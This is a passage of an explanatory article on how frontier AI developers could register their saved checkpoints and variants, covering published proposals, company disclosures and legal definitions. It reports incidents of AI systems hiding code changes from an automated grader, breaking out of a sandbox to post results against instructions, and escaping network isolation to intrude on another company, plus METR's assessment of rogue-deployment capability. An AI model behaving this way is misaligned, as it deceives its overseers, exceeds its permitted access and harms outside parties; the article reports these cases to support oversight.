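# Registries of frontier AI checkpoints and variants inside the companies that develop them

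## What checkpoints and variants are, and why a developer would register them

A checkpoint register is an AI developer's list of the saved versions of its own models, with a record for each. The companies that would need one train frontier models, meaning models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The public knows these models by their product names, but inside the company each name covers a large collection of saved versions. Most of these will never reach a customer, and a few can do things that the product cannot do or has been trained to refuse.

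A model consists of its weights and the code that runs them. RAND, a US research institute, defines weights as all the learnable parameters that come out of training. They are numbers, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. A variant is a model made from another model by further training, distillation, compression or a change of safeguards. Anyone with a checkpoint, suitable code and enough hardware has a working model, so a forgotten checkpoint can matter a great deal.

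### How one model becomes thousands of files

Development starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The training software repeatedly feeds the model a batch of text, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A frontier run continues like this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Some of the chips will fail along the way, so the software saves the weights to storage at regular intervals. Each save is called a checkpoint, and one run can leave hundreds. Engineers restart from the latest checkpoint after a crash and return to older ones when a run becomes unstable. Researchers also use the series to see when an ability first appeared.

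Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further, first on example conversations and then usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Teams usually start several runs from the same checkpoint with different data or scoring rules, abandon most of them and continue from the best. The saved files form a tree, with the pretraining checkpoints as the trunk and the later runs as branches.

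Other variants are made from the finished model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller and cheaper model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Their weights may have nothing numerically in common, so comparing the files would not reveal the relationship. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, but the rounding can slightly change the model's behaviour, so a test of the original is only indirect evidence about the copy.

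Developers also keep helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The main reason to keep them is to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic. The company used a helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in a trial of how much AI helps people with virology protocols. The comparison groups had Claude Opus 4.6 or no AI help.

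Suppose that one model's development has left 2,125 saved files of all these kinds, most of them routine saves from training runs. That is far too many for anyone to remember. The register is the developer's own list of such checkpoints and variants, and an entry is the record for one of them. Lineage is the record of the models, data and code that went into a model, and of the models later made from it. The developer decides separately how many of the 2,125 files deserve their own entries.

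### Why unreleased versions matter

Internal deployment means making a model available for use inside the company that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes three ways it can differ from a public release. First, a company can use a model at any stage of development, including before adding refusal training or filters. Because safeguards often reduce capability somewhat, Stix and colleagues expect pressure to keep the internal ones weaker. Second, staff may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), and the model may be able to reach computing clusters, internal code or even its successor's weights and training process. Third, the company can apply the model to work that it would never give to an outsider's chatbot, above all AI research.

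In 2025, Stix and colleagues called much of this speculative, because outsiders could see almost nothing of what companies did internally. Somewhat more is known now. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that frontier companies often use helpful-only models for their own research. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. They also report that Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April for a small group of cybersecurity partners. During those six weeks, Anthropic was using a stronger model than any it had made available to the public.

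METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and for this pilot Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust. The assessment relied on the companies' cooperation, since they could redact material and could have left the pilot silently. Its findings still concern models that were in use in early 2026 rather than hypothetical future systems.

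None of this requires a release. METR made this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post that criticised the habit of concentrating safety tests just before launch. Testing at launch makes sense for cars and toys, where the danger is mostly to the customer. A powerful model can do harm earlier, because outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it, and an AI agent pursuing goals that nobody intended may sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, possibly during training. METR added that even storing the weights could be an unacceptable security threat. A company can end the risks of internal use by ending the use, and can take a model off its public service, but the risk of theft remains as long as it holds poorly protected weights.

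Some considerations weaken the case for a register. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that internal users are employees, not anonymous strangers, and that the company controls the environment, which is part of why it accepts weaker safeguards there. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and may be harder. Most of the 2,125 files in the example family are half-trained saves that are worse than the released model in every respect. The case for a register rests on only a few unreleased files being dangerous, and on the difficulty of identifying them from a list of folder names.

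### Four questions

Staff could use a good register to find out which models exist, what each was made from, what the company knows about their risks, and who may use them. Without one, even a competent company could face ordinary situations in which nobody can answer these questions.

The first reason to register checkpoints and variants is to know which ones exist. If intruders get into one of the storage clusters that hold the example family, the security team has to establish which models they could have copied. The product team can account for its own files, but the rest sit in folders with names like "retry_final_2", and the people who created half of them have left. Outsiders are in a worse position, since regulators, as Kwon and Casper point out, have no reliable way to determine for themselves which internal systems exist. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a related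 problem for auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which they call portfolio blindness. An audit can correctly establish that a company controls its flagship model well but miss a riskier research model or post-training variant elsewhere in the company.

Developers need to know what each model was made from so that they can trace the effects of training mistakes. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. The incidents affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic said it was unsure how far the error had changed Mythos Preview's final reasoning. Those models have names, but a mistake can also affect models that are harder to identify. If the same error occurred in one reinforcement learning run of the example family,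 and three teams had since built on a checkpoint from that run, one of them by distillation, nobody could list the descendants without lineage records. Such untracked descendants may be common, since Stix and colleagues relay an account that some organisations let staff fine-tune base models into versions that are hard to track, which other employees might then reuse without checking them.

Developers can also lose track of what they know about a model's risks. Suppose an evaluation team tests a checkpoint in March for its ability to help with biological weapons and files the reassuring result under the model's product name. Training continues for five weeks. In May a manager asks whether the version researchers are now using passed the test, and the evaluators cannot say which file they tested. The extra training may have made no difference, but Delaney and colleagues warn that internal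 models often change through short-lived variants and small experiments, and that changes that look insignificant individually can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the company assessed.

A developer can lose track of who may use a model. Suppose a safety team makes a helpful-only variant for a six-week trial and leaves the folder in place afterward. A year later, an engineer on another project finds the variant convenient for generating training data because it never refuses. The engineer's account can open the folder, so the use looks legitimate, but no one left at the company knows whether anybody approved the variant for anything beyond the trial.

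### Access controls, activity logs and model cards

A developer will already have systems that hold some of this information, but they are not enough. When the engineer opened the folder, an access-control system found the account on a list of permissions and granted access. Such a system enforces a decision about who can reach a file, but it does not normally record the reasons for the decision or its intended limits. It will also treat a helpful-only variant like any other file unless somebody has marked the difference.

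An activity log then recorded the account, the time and the file path. An investigator could use the log to reconstruct what the engineer did, but would still have to find out which model was stored at that path and what it could do. The log has no entries for a checkpoint that nobody has touched since logging began.

A model card, or system card, is a document about a model's abilities, test results and safeguards, which companies usually publish at release. It normally goes into far more depth than a register entry would, but it covers only one or a few models out of the whole family. Some cards mention the others in passing, which is useful but doesn't amount to an inventory. For example, Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview mentions helpful-only snapshots that existed alongside the standard model during training.

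A register mainly gives each model one entry and one identifier. Staff can then attach permissions, log lines and test reports to that identifier, and the engineer's colleagues can look up what the variant was for.

### How close published proposals come

Researchers have proposed many mechanisms for governing internal deployment. These overlap with a register in many ways, but they apply almost entirely to models that are in use or about to be used.

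In its 2025 post, METR asks for earlier testing, better internal monitoring and security, and more disclosure of a company's policies and its models' dangerous capabilities, but not for a register. Stix and colleagues go into more organisational detail. They want companies to evaluate a system before deploying it internally, have a board decide whether to allow the deployment, set a usage policy with tiers of access, and prepare a system card for the staff who will use the system. They also call for "bookkeeping" to support audit trails, though they mention it alongside tools that monitor use, such as dashboards and system logs. A company that did all of this would know a lot about the risks and permitted uses of each system that came before the board, but the board would not review checkpoints that nobody proposed to deploy.

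*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest thing to a template for a register entry. Its table of suggested disclosures covers how an internal model relates to the public ones (same family, fine-tuned or distilled), which safeguards apply and how the developer has tested them, which uses the developer prohibits, and who has access. A register would need similar fields. But the table describes what to tell outsiders about models that do "privileged tasks" such as AI research, evaluation or generating training data, so it doesn't cover a stored checkpoint that isn't used for anything.

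Delaney and colleagues deliberately narrow the scope further. In their scheme, a developer needs to report a system if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released. If several similar models are in use, the developer can report only the riskiest and explain why its safety argument extends to the others. This seems right for reports to a regulator, since 2,125 separate safety arguments would be too many. But it assumes that someone inside the company has compared the models, which is hard to do without a list of them.

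Brundage and colleagues come closest to proposing such a registry. For the most demanding audits, they want ways to detect that a company has withheld something, including random samples of lineage records and an accounting of computing power that could reveal significant systems the auditors had never assessed. These checks would work far better if auditors could compare their findings with a complete internal inventory, but Brundage and colleagues do not set out what that inventory should contain or propose one entry per checkpoint.

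Proposals aimed at governments mostly concern visibility. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney recommend that the US government see more of companies' internal systems through expanded evaluations. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to have visibility into the frontier models that companies deploy internally. Under the national registries proposed in *AI Model Registries* (2024), developers would report models before deploying them publicly, so the registries would not cover models that a company never releases.

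The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI starts from possession instead of use. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, it calls for providers to keep a secure internal registry of all the devices and locations where they store the parameters of unreleased models, which would include idle checkpoints. But the registry lists only places, so a security team could use it to find out which machines to guard and still not know which models on them had no safeguards.

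## What developers have disclosed about tracking their unreleased models

No frontier developer appears to have publicly described a complete register of its saved models. Several have described reviews, access limits and monitoring that would be hard to run without some record of which model is which, so most of the public evidence is indirect. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed much more than the others.

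### The 2025 survey

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the company survey behind the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies on safety. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition answered the survey (Fortune, 2025): Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Meta, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Of the 34 questions, 16 dealt with whistleblowing and three with internal deployment, and none of those three asked whether a company keeps a list of its models.

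The Future of Life Institute published the answers as a table, but the columns run together in the text version. OpenAI's answers are identifiable because they cite its Preparedness Framework. Most of the others can't be reliably matched to a company.

One question was whether outside safety tests had come before or after "broad internal deployment", meaning broad staff access to a model. One company had finished the tests before deployment, and another had finished them only afterwards. A third had finished the tests for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), scheming and offensive hacking beforehand, but apparently not the rest.

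The institute also asked how much safety testing a company requires before broad internal use. One respondent had no formal requirements, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI's answer relied on its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical", the highest capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI added that it had no such model at the time. It later wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. By November, both GPT-6.2 models carried the Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

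The last question was about safeguards on internal use. Two companies said they restrict helpful-only models and grant temporary access to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. One of them also logged all inputs and outputs from internal use of its models and kept the logs for at least 30 days. The other applied protections against misuse while a model was running. OpenAI referred back to its previous answer. The remaining reply described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied with the product, the type of harm and the use. This reply was probably Google DeepMind's, since both it and the company's column come last.

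The answers about helpful-only models matter most for a register. To put a time limit on access to these models, a company has to know which models they are, who has access and when that access ends. Under such a rule, the engineer who found an abandoned helpful-only variant convenient for generating data would have had to apply for access to it. But a company could enforce the rule with one locked folder and a spreadsheet, which would miss any helpful-only variant that a researcher had saved elsewhere. The answers are therefore decent evidence that two companies keep partial lists.

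A newer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, added the developer Mistral. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or a D-. Each grade combines ten indicators, so even the B+ is little evidence about internal records in particular.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's most useful disclosure concerns Claude Mythos Preview, because the company itself published the dates that Delaney and colleagues give. An early version was in internal use from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic also held a 24-hour review before it opened the model to staff.

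A review like this requires records. The reviewers have to know which checkpoint they are judging, which tests were run on it, and which protections will apply when staff use it. Someone has to record the decision, and the engineers who then open access have to serve the same checkpoint, because a later one might behave differently.

All of this could fit on a page of notes about one model, though, and the review did not require anyone to list the other checkpoints from the same training runs. Anthropic did track some of them, since its system card reports tests on helpful-only snapshots. The description "early version" also implies that staff later received newer ones. It is unknown whether each newer version had its own review or inherited the February result.

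Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries of its released models in an online Transparency Hub. The summaries all use the same headings, including acceptable uses, release date, training data and test results, so their layout is already close to that of a register entry. Anthropic also uses one model's results to draw conclusions about another. For example, it concluded that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 did not cross its higher threshold for accelerating AI research, because the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed it. This argument depends on reliable results for the stronger model and good grounds for judging it more capable. Anthropic could presumably make the same argument about an unreleased variant if it had a record of the variant.

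Anthropic evidently also keeps transcripts of at least some training sessions and can find old ones. It had seen Claude hide changes to code from the automated system that graded its work, and it later used transcripts of those sessions as a test. Researchers gave the transcripts to several Claude models and asked for a summary of the work, without asking directly about the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time. It is unclear from the account of the test whether Anthropic could also find the checkpoint that produced each transcript.

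### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI has said more about how a model moves through the company, largely because of a security failure in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company now uses. It distinguishes three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes reports that both a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

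日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in Japanese, gives a more detailed account of OpenAI's safeguards for models in development. During research, models run in isolated environments. Before one leaves isolation, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors could catch it if it did not. Some of these tests replay past sessions of Codex, the company's coding assistant. Employees then use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from the period of staff use. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes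 assessing risks before deployment.

Most of this would be hard to do without records for individual models. The old alerts, for example, are useful only if the reviewers know which version set off each one. It seems safe to infer that OpenAI can list the models it has opened to staff and those it has released.

The evidence for a list of everything still in research is much weaker. The reviews happen when a model is about to move to a new stage, so a checkpoint that nobody tries to move is never reviewed. The July break-in is a good reason to worry about these checkpoints. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A pre-release review would never have covered it. OpenAI's investigators could at least identify the model afterwards, and they described it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

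Both news accounts follow a single model from research to release, so they also leave unclear how OpenAI handles variants made along the way. If a team makes a helpful-only variant halfway through, it could stay in the research stage indefinitely, go through its own review before any staff use it, or be treated as the same model as its parent. These options differ a lot in risk.

### One name for several checkpoints

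An episode from earlier in 2026 shows why a model's name isn't a precise enough record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and that some employees could use under monitoring. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and then posted the results to GitHub.

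OpenAI paused access after incidents like this one. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions. Then it restored limited access. Because of the extra training, the model employees got back probably had different weights from the one they had lost. OpenAI treats both as one model, which is reasonable in a public article, but in a register they would be two checkpoints, because someone reading an old test result or access grant would need to know which one it referred to.

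OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place, so it must have kept fairly good records of the sessions. It warned, however, that it could not reconstruct the original environments perfectly. The model's behaviour depended on the tools, files and permissions around it as well as on its weights, so saving the right weights would not have solved this problem.

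Some of OpenAI's rules depend on knowing how capable each model is. In August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher", and then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The rule is easy to apply to a finished model with a familiar name, but a half-trained checkpoint or a small model distilled from Astra has no obvious capability class until somebody tests it or decides that it inherits its parent's. OpenAI may well have a procedure for this, but the published rule does not require a central list, because the team running each job could make the decision itself.

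Developers probably also keep records of individual training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It presented its guidelines as early ones and full safety cases as a goal. OpenAI has also bought Neptune, which makes experiment-tracking software. The trade article *Why OpenAI Buying Neptune Matters for AI Ops Teams* describes tools for monitoring training and comparing thousands of runs. Records like these would make it much easier to work out where a checkpoint came from. But one run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, and a record of the run may not show which of them still exist or who has copied them.

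### Running jobs and stored models

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs running models across the company's research computers and can stop them quickly. This is probably the closest thing to a company-wide inventory that any developer has publicly described, although it lists running jobs rather than stored models.

A job is a piece of work that a computer is doing now, such as generating answers for an evaluation, using a checkpoint loaded from storage. Suppose that forty jobs are running on the example family and that they use three checkpoints between them. A perfect list of jobs would point to those three files and leave out the other 2,122, including the abandoned helpful-only variant until somebody loaded it.

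The difference matters most for theft. A thief can copy a checkpoint out of storage without running it on the company's computers, so the copying need not create a model job. Stopping every job would also leave every file in place. A job list is better suited to the danger OpenAI built the system for, a model doing something harmful while it runs. If each job's record identified the exact file the job had loaded, the list could also help correct a register by showing which files in use had no entry.

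### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Little evidence is available for the remaining companies. Delaney and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives examples of protections for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. Staff would have to identify those deployments before they could protect them, which suggests that the company keeps some record of models in internal use, though not necessarily of idle ones.

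Google and Meta were also among the four companies in METR's pilot. To give METR access to its most capable internal models, each company must have known which models those were, or at least believed it did. This is the strongest evidence available for Meta, which did not answer the institute's survey, but it is weak because a company can know which model is its best without knowing how many variants of it are in storage.

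xAI and Z.ai did answer the survey, and a small deduction is possible. If the "nuanced" reply was Google DeepMind's, the two companies that restrict helpful-only models must come from among Anthropic, xAI and Z.ai. At least one of xAI and Z.ai then has such a restriction, and so presumably some way of telling which of its models are helpful-only. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not take part, which leaves even this much unknown for them.

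### Why silence proves little

Any of these companies may have a thorough register that it has chosen not to discuss. Publishing a full register would show thieves which files to look for and competitors which models were coming. A company could disclose that it has a register without revealing the contents, but the three survey questions on internal deployment did not call for that. Restarting a large training run after a crash also requires a good deal of record-keeping, so it would be surprising if any frontier developer had no records of its checkpoints.

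The published documents do not show whether those records are complete or connected. Everything that Anthropic and OpenAI have described could be done with separate lists, one held by the people who run training, another by the evaluators and a third by whoever manages staff access. Those lists might not match, and they might omit checkpoints that no team is using. Outside assessors, such as the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, might be able to find out if their agreed scope allowed it. They would need to compare the lists with the files in storage to find any that were not recorded.

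## Deciding which checkpoints and variants get their own entry

A developer has to decide which models and files get their own entry before it can compare its lists with the files in storage. One entry per model family would be too coarse, because a helpful-only model would share an entry with the public product, but one entry per saved file may be too many to keep accurate.

The example family is a way to test the options. The developer saved 100 checkpoints during pretraining. It then started 40 post-training runs (further training after pretraining) and saved 50 checkpoints from each. Two distillation runs left 10 checkpoints each, and engineers made five quantised copies of finished models. Staff or evaluators have used 60 of these files for purposes such as tests, trials or daily work. Nine of the 60 differ enough from related files in capability, safeguards or training method to change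 the risk.

| Kind of file | Files | Versions that change the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoints | 100 | 1 base model |
| Checkpoints from 40 post-training runs | 2,000 | 3 helpful-only models, 2 release candidates, 1 long-running agent |
| Checkpoints from 2 distillation runs | 20 | 2 distilled models |
| Quantised copies | 5 | none |
| Total | 2,125 | 9 |

The base model is the last pretraining checkpoint. The release candidates are the two versions the company considered for its public product. The long-running agent is a variant trained to work alone for days at a time. Most of the other 51 used files are intermediate versions that evaluators tested to see how a run was going.

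### Three simple rules

The most thorough rule is to give every file its own entry. Suppose a full entry, covering origin, test results, safeguards and permitted uses, takes a staff member two hours. The family would need 4,250 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work, and the developer has other families. Most of that work would be wasted, because nearly all of the files were never tested and have no results to record. The nine entries that matter would be hard to find among the rest, and no more reliable, because people who fill in thousands of near-identical forms tend to copy the last one.

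A second rule is to give an entry to every version that somebody uses, which is close to what most published proposals imply. The sixty entries would take 120 hours, or three weeks. The rule's main weakness is that it leaves out unused files that are worth stealing. The 2,065 unused files include the second-to-last pretraining checkpoint, which is almost as capable as the base model and also has no refusal training. An intruder who copied it would gain nearly as much as by copying the base model, and the security team would find no entry for it. Also, unless staff have to register a file before they use it, the entry will appear only after the risk has begun.

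The developer could instead write entries only for versions that change the risk. Nine entries would take 18 hours to write, and a board could read them all in an afternoon. But the family has nine distinct kinds of model and many more dangerous files. If each of the three helpful-only models came at the end of its own run, those runs also left 147 other files, many of which would also comply with harmful requests.

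This rule also depends on someone recognising the important versions in advance. Developers often learn that a variant behaves differently by testing it, but they test only some variants. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on chemistry papers for an innocent reason may not realise that the result needs an entry.

### A short record for every file and a full entry for some

Deciding which checkpoints and variants get their own entry is difficult when one kind of record serves two purposes. A security team needs to know about every file, while a manager deciding about access needs a careful account of a few. A developer could automatically create a minimal record of every file and ask people to write full entries only for some.

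The training software would write the minimal record whenever it saved a file. The record would give the file's location, the time, the run that produced it and the checkpoint the run started from. It would also include a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that in practice changes whenever the file does, and labels from the run's settings or the parent checkpoint, such as "no refusal training". Once engineers had built this, 2,125 minimal records would take almost no staff time.

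Staff would write full entries for the nine versions that change the risk. Before anyone used another file, someone would have to link it to one of those entries and note why the entry still applied, or write a new entry. If each link takes ten minutes, linking the other 51 used files takes 8.5 hours. With the nine full entries at two hours each, the total is 26.5 hours, compared with 120 hours for 60 full entries.

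The tiered rule works fairly well in the situations that opened this reference. If intruders reached a cluster that held one helpful-only run, a register of nine versions would list only one of the 50 files there, whereas under the tiered rule the security team would find all 50, each labelled as lacking refusal training. The engineer who found the abandoned helpful-only variant would also find a full entry with its permitted uses. The manager who asked in May about a test from March would at least learn that the file had changed since then, and who had judged that the old result still applied.

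The tiered rule also has weaknesses. A researcher who copies a model by hand, or trains one with unusual software, may leave no minimal record. An inherited label can be wrong, for example if later training restores the refusals. The cautious choice is to keep the label until a test shows that it no longer applies, even though some harmless files will then look dangerous. The person who links a file to an existing entry may also be mistaken. The case for the rule rests on how the records would be used, and no developer has published results from trying it.

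### Copies, merges, adapters and tools

Some variants don't fit neatly into these rules. Quantised copies are probably the easiest of them to handle. A link to the original's full entry should be enough if somebody reruns the most important safety tests on the copy. The registry should also record the copy's size, because a smaller file is quicker to steal and runs on cheaper hardware, which can make the copy a more attractive target than the original even if the two behave identically.

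Merged models are harder to decide on. Engineers can merge two models, usually ones descended from the same base model, by averaging their weights. This takes almost no computing power, so a rule based only on the amount of new training would miss it. The two parents' test results may differ. If a team averaged a release candidate with a helpful-only model, nobody could predict from the parents' results how often the merged model would refuse, so it would need a full entry. A merge of neighbouring checkpoints from one run is much less worrying, and a link would normally be enough.

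An adapter is a small file of extra weights that software loads on top of an unchanged model. It may be a hundredth of the model's size or less. Loading one does not alter the main file's hash, so a register that listed only full-sized models would show no change. Yet an adapter can contain the whole effect of a fine-tuning run. Delaney and colleagues cite a paper by Qi and colleagues which found that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when nobody intends it to. An adapter that removed refusals would turn a release candidate into something close to a helpful-only model.

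The combination of model and adapter therefore needs the full entry. Five models and 20 adapters could give 100 combinations, most of which nobody will run. The developer can keep a minimal record of each adapter file and write or link a full entry when somebody wants to use a particular pair.

New system prompts and tools change what a model does without changing its weights, and published advice on how to treat these changes conflicts. Delaney and colleagues treat a single new tool, a repaired tool or an updated system prompt as a minor change that the developer can mention in its next quarterly report. Kwon and Casper point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Its examples of changes that can require an updated report include access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a request.

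Giving a model a calculator hardly matters, but permission to start training runs could matter more than weeks of fine-tuning. A sensible register would keep one entry for each set of weights and list under it the setups in which staff run them, with dates. A manager could then see that researchers had used the same checkpoint first as a chatbot and later as an agent with access to the company's code. The list should also record the removal of a filter outside the model, because this changes the safeguards but not the weights.

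### When the law counts a model as new

Lawmakers and regulators have faced a similar question, usually because they had to decide when a company owes a new document. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give the broadest answer. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the same developer does to the model afterwards, both before and after release. It defines "model" broadly because distillation, quantisation and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

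On this reading, the 100 pretraining checkpoints, the 2,000 post-training checkpoints and the five quantised copies are all one model. The status of the 20 distilled checkpoints is less certain. If the smaller models had large pretraining runs of their own, each is arguably a separate model. The annex on counting compute (the number of calculations used in training) gives some support for this, because a developer need not count the compute that trained the larger model towards the smaller one's total. The developer would have to count the compute used to generate training data with the larger model, unless the data were public.

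The broad definition suits the Commission's purpose. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, and they would find this harder to avoid if a new version did not count as a new model. But the definition is of little use for deciding what to put in a register, because a helpful-only model and the public product count as the same model.

The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵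 operations for a model classed as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. The Commission also reasons that the original developer could not be expected to foresee the effects of such a large modification. It concedes that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

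Borrowing this test for a register would be a mistake. If a team removed a model's refusals with a thousandth of the original compute, the change would fall more than 300 times below the threshold but still produce one of the nine versions that matter most. The Commission also did not intend the test for changes a developer makes to its own model. The threshold applies only to outside modifiers, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines.

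California leaves more of the decision to the company. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires a large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a variant that never leaves the company does not trigger this report, though companies have other duties concerning internal use.

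SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that starts just below the threshold can therefore cross it through further training. A register could help a developer notice this if its minimal records included the compute used in each run.

An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), came closer to listing variants. It would have covered "derivatives" of a large model as well as the model itself. These included an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, and a copy modified after training by something other than fine-tuning. The bill's definition of a post-training modification included giving a model tools or data and removing safeguards. This fits the hard cases much better than the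 EU's lifecycle does. The governor vetoed the bill on the grounds that it overreached and set stringent standards for basic AI functions, according to USSC's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

SB 1047 also had to distinguish derivatives from new models. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a version that set the threshold at fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original model's compute. The later text instead used a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, together with a cost of more than $10 million. A percentage threshold allows larger modifications as models grow, but a fixed one becomes stricter. The fixed threshold is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, close to the EU's one-third, and only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷.

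The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a cheap run that removes a model's refusals, even though the bill elsewhere treats removing safeguards as a modification. The cost condition seems intended to spare small developers who adapt open models. The same exclusion would be dangerous in a company's internal register, because cheap changes are the easiest for staff to make without telling anyone.

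These tests had not obviously changed by late 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists amendments that the EU made to its AI Act in July 2026, none of which concerns when a model counts as new. The law firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, which are themselves dated 2025, but it describes the same threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still has the one-third test and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The EU's AI Office has begun that enforcement, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

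CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses a similarly named test, "substantial modification", which applies to AI systems (products built around a model). It can matter when a company moves a system into a high-risk area. For example, a hospital might trigger it by giving a chatbot a new medical task, even if no one changes the model's weights.

California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Those terms don't include "substantially modified", so companies may continue to set that standard themselves.

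A developer will have to follow these definitions when it reports to governments, but it need not organise its register around them. It can give each full entry a field that records which legal model the version belongs to. Nearly all versions in the example family would have the same value in that field for the EU, but they could still have separate entries.

### A decision tree for reporting

Delaney and colleagues offer a decision tree for deciding when a developer should send a regulator a new report on its internal models. This test is closer to what a register needs.

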